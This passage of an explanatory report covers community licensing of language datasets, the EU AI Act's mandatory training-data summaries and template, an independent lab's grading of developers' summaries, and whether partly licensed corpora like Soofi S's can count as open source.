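of the original cost, enough for about 1.6 more hours. Even if income also rose with the size of the collection, the total would stay below 12 hours. Either the paper leaves out an assumption or the projection is wrong. The paper reports no actual sales and no case of anyone enforcing the licence, though it appeared alongside the dataset, which is too early to expect either.

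The free version can also exclude projects that the community might like. GPT-NL, for example, does not accept text under non-commercial or share-alike terms, and this licence has both.

### The Mozilla Data Collective

Te Hiku and the isiXhosa team each had to work out their own terms. The Mozilla Data Collective, a platform that opened in November 2025, lets any community sell its datasets and set their terms of use, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025). The Collective says communities can apply an existing licence or write their own.

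The uploader makes the decisions and isn't always a community. A university that recorded villagers ten years ago could presumably set the price for their speech without asking them again. Users' obligations depend on the licence. The platform enforces terms mainly by controlling access, and it was introducing further controls over who can download a dataset, on what terms and at what price. The Mozilla Foundation described these controls as an early test version.

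Common Voice moved there in October 2025. Its recordings are still CC0, but the Mozilla Foundation now requires downloaders to create an account and accept terms of service. This should make the list of downloaders more reliable, but the list won't cover older copies, which people can still share without an account.

### Open release or community control

Supporters of open release say AI systems can't support a language without plenty of good, freely available text. One person interviewed for VentureBeat's *Cohere for AI launches open source LLM for 101 languages* said large datasets would preserve languages and cultures as AI spreads. Speakers may also build things that no company would. For example, Aya's Malagasy ambassador planned events to develop speech tools for people who can't read, using the project's data.

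Rajab and colleagues' own work provides some recent evidence for this side. Their project was designed to keep outsiders from profiting freely, but it depended on text and a model that others had made available. The speakers read from a publicly available government magazine. To test the recordings, the researchers fine-tuned an open model from Meta, a large American company, that covers over 1,000 languages. They then published the improved models.

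*Swivuriso* (2025), a paper on a multilingual South African speech dataset, warns that standard licences can unintentionally undermine a community's ownership of its material. It presents Esethu and a similar African licence, NOODL, as part of a wider move towards sharing the benefits. But the paper also reports that restricted access to AI resources still holds back many researchers in poorer countries. Waiving fees for African companies helps with this problem, unlike refusing to share.

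Restrictive licences can also lead to more sharing. Rajab and colleagues mention a project in Namibia that produced over 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga with English translations. The project never released them, because no licence would have ensured that the people who made the data benefited. The alternative to a restrictive licence there was no release at all, so comparing such licences only with open ones overstates how much they limit sharing.

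The disagreement is largely about who will use free text first and what speakers will get in return. If a foreign company builds a good isiXhosa assistant and charges South Africans for it, supporters of open release can correctly say that the assistant exists, and supporters of control can correctly say that the money leaves the country. Neither side has much evidence on later effects, such as whether children speak the language more or local firms survive, because most of the licences and platforms are too new.

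A community that is unsure whether to open its collection has one good reason to control access at first, because it can still open the collection later but can't take back copies people have already made. The drawback of waiting is that companies will go on building models for the language from whatever the web contains, which for many small languages means scripture, mislabelled pages and poor machine translation.

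## What the European Union's mandatory data summaries reveal

Publishers and speakers can object to the use of their text only if they know about it, and most large developers haven't told them. The Reuters article *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) describes training data as one of the industry's "most closely guarded secrets". The new rules, part of the EU's AI Act, require developers to disclose some information about it.

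Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The summary must cover the data used at every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, whether or not it is under copyright. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties but not from this one, so the Apertus team must publish a summary, as OpenAI must.

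The Act's preamble sets two competing aims for the summary. The summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but it should also protect trade secrets and be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed".

### What developers must name

The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025, after a consultation that drew over 430 responses. These are its main fields:

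| Part of the template | What the provider must state | What may stay vague or unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Contact details, model versions, any base model | |
| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | The actual figure |
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" one, with a link | The names of the others |
| Text licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any | Who supplied it, and how much |
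| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones, if publicly known | The names of the others |
| Pages the provider crawled | Crawlers, dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains |
| Users' data | Whether it came from chats or from other services | What the data contained |
| Text written by AI models | The models used, if they are on the market | The names of unreleased models |
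| Opt-outs and illegal content | Which opt-out signals the provider obeyed, and how it removed illegal content | The details of the filters |

The template's size ranges are so wide that the 36 billion tokens behind the first Bielik model and the 2 trillion used for GPT-NL fall in the same one. So do all three of PLLuM's conflicting figures for its commercially usable text. Open Future, which had drafted a blueprint for the template, had asked for precise figures. Its paper *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomes the Commission's use of Open Future's categories but complains that much of the detail was watered down.

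A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text or images. If a company trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is

0.03 × 10 trillion = 300 billion tokens

That company could use all 154 billion tokens of the German Commons without naming it, while a national project with 40 billion tokens of public text would have to name any collection larger than 1.2 billion tokens. The largest developers can therefore leave out the kind of collection that matters most to a small language.

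The list of domains covers only pages that the provider crawled or paid someone to crawl. A developer who takes pages from Common Crawl can name it as a public dataset and list no domains. Most of the national projects get their web text this way, so their summaries would not include the Frisian village newspaper's address. A large company's summary might not include it either. A company that crawled 10 million domains would list one million of them, which could easily leave out a village paper.

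MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of the requirement to list the top 10% of domains. This most naturally means a tenth of all domains by number, starting with those that supplied the most content. It could also be read as the domains that together hold a tenth of the content, a far shorter list. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

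A developer who becomes the provider of a modified model reports only the text used for the modification, and names the base model. The base model's summary should cover the rest, but models already on the market before August 2025 don't need one until August 2027. The Mistral model that Bielik started from may therefore not have a summary yet. Google has published one for Gemma 4, the base model for Norway's latest Borealis preview.

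Providers don't have to list individual works, reveal how much each source contributed or describe most of their filtering. The required questions on processing concern opt-outs and illegal content, and a provider can answer the one on illegal content by mentioning keyword lists or classifiers. A developer who used the C4 blocklist could write "keyword filtering" without saying which words were on the list or whose pages it removed. Providers can also leave out quality filters, language identification and the masking of personal data.

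### The first year, and the first formal requests

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of older models may leave gaps in their summaries if the information no longer exists or would be unreasonably hard to recover, but they must explain each gap.

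Most large developers published no summary in the first year. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI and Google had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes Google for releasing Gemini 3 Pro with only a short list of broad data categories, including data from its business operations and its workforce.

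Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. They included developers that had published no summary and others that hadn't answered informal questions. The Commission did not name the companies. A company that ignores a formal request gets a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

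The Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. No fine over a summary seems to have become public by early December.

A complaint has limited use because the AI Office checks only whether a provider filled in the template properly, not whether a particular article was in the corpus. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission promises to look into further ways for rightsholders to get the information they need. In September it opened a consultation on copyright that included AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

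### Grading the summaries

Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, and Gahntz leads the Mozilla Foundation's work on AI policy. Mozilla paid for the study. The three researchers broke the template down into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives a contact address and whether a link leads to the right dataset. Each question belongs to one of six qualities:

- Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, which make up the grade for transparency.
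- Accessibility and comprehension, which make up the grade for usefulness.

An evaluator gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and multiplies it by a weight between 1 and 25. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* (2026) explains the effect with two questions, one of weight 25 and one of weight 1. A provider that answered only the minor one would score

1 / (25 + 1) ≈ 4%

A score of at least 95% earns an A+, 90% an A, 80% a B+, 75% a B, 60% a C+, 50% a C, 40% a D+ and 25% a D. Anything lower is an F.

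In January 2026 the researchers found only five documents to grade. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026) listed 80 summaries, and the lab had graded 64 of them. The six large developers missing in January had each published at least one. The EU's power to fine developers probably contributed to the increase, though they had also had more time to publish.

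The lab lists another 46 models that in its preliminary view need a summary and don't seem to have one. Google made 14 of them, and Cohere's Tiny Aya Base is also on the list. The lab may have missed some summaries, since it describes finding them as the hardest part of its work.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
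| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Luciole Base | OpenLLM France | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| PLLuM 12B base (2512) | Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs | B+ | C+ |
| Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
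| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |

No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI scored above a C+ on either measure. Across all developers, 27 of the 64 graded summaries scored below a C for usefulness.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same three researchers, was written when the large developers had still published nothing. It argues that if small teams can produce a good summary, well-funded companies can too. This is a fair point about the work involved, but Pleias, the company behind Common Corpus, builds on text that anyone may download, so it loses nothing by naming its sources. A company with private licences, its own crawlers and millions of users has more fields to fill in and more to lose by disclosing its sources.

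National-language models don't always get good grades either. The two Polish summaries were graded no higher for usefulness than the one for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and FastwebMIIA, from the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, got a C and a C+. Luciole's grade for usefulness was A+ for the base model but B+ for the version trained to follow instructions.

### The best and worst of the first five

In January, the first Apertus summary had the highest transparency score and a document about Microsoft's Phi-4 had the lowest. The table shows their scores for each part of the template.

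| Part of the template | Apertus | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The document as a whole | 87% | 87% |
| General information | 75% | 71% |
| Public datasets | 100% | 4% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 54% |
| Crawled pages | 100% | 0% |
| Users' data | 100% | 0% |
| Text from AI models, and other data | 100% | 9% |
| Opt-outs and illegal content | 100% | 52% |
| **Overall** | **93% (A)** | **33% (D)** |

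The two documents identified the model and its maker about equally well. They differed almost entirely in the fields about where the data came from. The Apertus team filled in each of these and stated which ones didn't apply. The Phi-4 document lacks the part on users' data. Microsoft responded to a question about using public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't answer the question.

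Publishers can look for their own pages in the datasets that the Apertus summary names, but the Phi-4 document points to almost no sources they could check. This lack of detail affects at least one other project, because the GPT-NL team used Phi-4 to rewrite its Wikidata sentences.

The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft. Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so its summary isn't due until 2027, and the researchers weren't sure that Microsoft meant this file to be the summary. They graded it because its structure closely matched the template and a reader would probably take it for the summary.

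### How far to trust a grade

The lab grades each summary without checking the corpus, and it assumes that what a provider writes is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. A developer who trained on a pirate library could leave it out of a neat, otherwise complete summary and still get an A+. Someone would need access to the corpus or an informant inside the company to catch the omission.

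A summary can also earn a good grade while disclosing very little. Bria AI, which makes image generators, reported that it trained only on licensed material, for which the template requires hardly any detail. Its summary scored 95% for usefulness in January and now has an A+. Photographers have no right to learn from the summary which agencies sold pictures to Bria.

The scoring reasonably skips questions that don't apply, so some grades depend on only part of the template. In January, Apertus got 97% for usefulness based on four of the eight parts. Version 1.5 still has an A+ for usefulness, although the Swiss National AI Institute ticked "yes" for crawlers without naming any. Version 1.5 has a lower transparency grade than the first version, possibly because of that omission.

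How the lab combines the parts can also change a grade. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of the scores for each part. For Bielik's usefulness, that average is about 83%, a B+, but the published score is 71%, a C+. According to the lab's methodology page, the evaluator instead adds up all the points and divides by the maximum. This gives more influence to parts with many heavily weighted questions, such as the one on crawled pages, where Bielik did badly. Either method is defensible, but the choice affects how Bielik compares with Luciole.

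The researchers set the weights by judgement and counted optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward providers who do more than the minimum, so a C doesn't prove that a provider has broken the law. For the first five summaries, one person scored each and a second checked the result, and no rightsholders or privacy groups had tested the questions. The method could easily account for a gap of one grade, but the gap between Apertus and Phi-4 is far too large to be explained this way.

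### What people can do with a good summary

Suppose the publisher of the Frisian newspaper has blocked GPTBot and wants to know whether a company respected that. With a good summary, the publisher can check the list of domains, search the named public datasets, and read which opt-out signals the company obeyed and when it collected web pages. If the newspaper isn't listed, the publisher can ask the company. The Commission recommends that companies answer such questions, but they don't have to. The publisher can also complain to the AI Office about a bad summary, or go to court over the copying itself.

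A court will want evidence that a work was used for training, and this can be hard to get. In his opinion on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that the publisher's articles had been used to train Gemini. This was one of his reasons for treating the questions about training as hypothetical. A summary might have provided the missing evidence, but only if it listed the publisher's website instead of just mentioning "news sites".

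The summary tells the baker less. It gives her a contact address and perhaps the name of a dataset that she can search for her own name. She could then use data protection law, which applies whatever the summary contains, to ask the company what data it holds about her. The AI Accountability Lab's *Recommendations* (2026) suggests linking the section on users' data to the information that companies must already give people under that law. This would help a chatbot's customers more than the baker, who never used a chatbot. The lab also wants a single public website for all the summaries, so that people don't have to hunt for them.

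Speakers of West Frisian can check the summaries' field on languages, but providers are instructed to focus on the EU's official languages, which do not include West Frisian, Basque or Catalan.

### The case for confidentiality

Developers have a serious argument for keeping some details of their training text private, because choosing and mixing it takes costly experiments. LLM-jp publishes how often it sampled each source, which saves anyone who copies its mix much of that work. A company that depends on selling its models could lose its advantage if it did the same. The European Commission accepted this argument, so providers don't have to disclose their mix. It also reasoned that the rightsholders in a licensing deal already know about the deal and don't need a public notice.

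The trade secrecy argument is weaker for the names of websites. A competitor can learn little from a list of domains about how a company filtered or weighted their pages, but a publisher can check whether its own site is listed. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that developers became secretive partly to avoid liability, and what happened to GEITje gives developers a reason to disclose less. For a rightsholder, though, the purpose of the rule is to help find possible infringement, and trade secrecy is a poor reason to hide it.

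The open projects show that publishing a full list of sources is possible. But most of them have public money or volunteers and don't depend on selling the model, so their example doesn't establish whether companies that sell models could do the same.

### Soofi S and the word "open"

Contracts can prevent even developers who want to publish everything from doing so. A German consortium trained Soofi S, a German and English model, in Munich between March and May 2026 with money from the federal economics ministry. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) call it "open-source" and compare it with other "fully open" models, but part of its corpus is commercially licensed text that they are not allowed to share.

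They document that text instead. For each source, the report lists the number of tokens and how many times the team repeated them. It also includes sources the team considered but didn't use. For the licensed part, it gives aggregate statistics and the exact share of the mixture. The EU template requires much less, since a provider can account for licensed text by ticking a box. The team also promises to release the model's weights, its training code and, where licences allow, the materials for rebuilding the corpus.

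Whether this makes Soofi S open source depends on the definition. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, published in 2024, allows training data that a developer can't share, as long as the developer describes it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent model. Stricter proposals would limit the term to models whose training data anyone may redistribute in full. The team's main claim is that Soofi S scores higher in English and German than any other fully open model it tested, including Olmo 3 and Apertus, but under a strict definition Soofi S would not be fully open itself.

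Supporters of the strict view compare training data to source code, which people need to properly check or change a program. Token counts don't show whether a licensed collection is full of scanning errors or contains a particular person's data. Outsiders also can't repeat the training run without buying the same licences, which may no longer be for sale.

But the strict rule would penalise developers who pay for text. GPT-NL could not qualify while it uses the newspapers' archives, however carefully TNO described them. A developer could meet the rule by using only old books, public documents and permissively licensed text, much as Pleias did with Common Corpus. This is feasible in French or English, but GPT-NL's low scores suggest that little such text exists in Dutch. A developer could also take ordinary web pages and declare them free to pass on, as LLM-jp does with most of its Japanese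 text. The resulting model would count as more open than Soofi S, even though its developer had not asked the pages' owners for permission.
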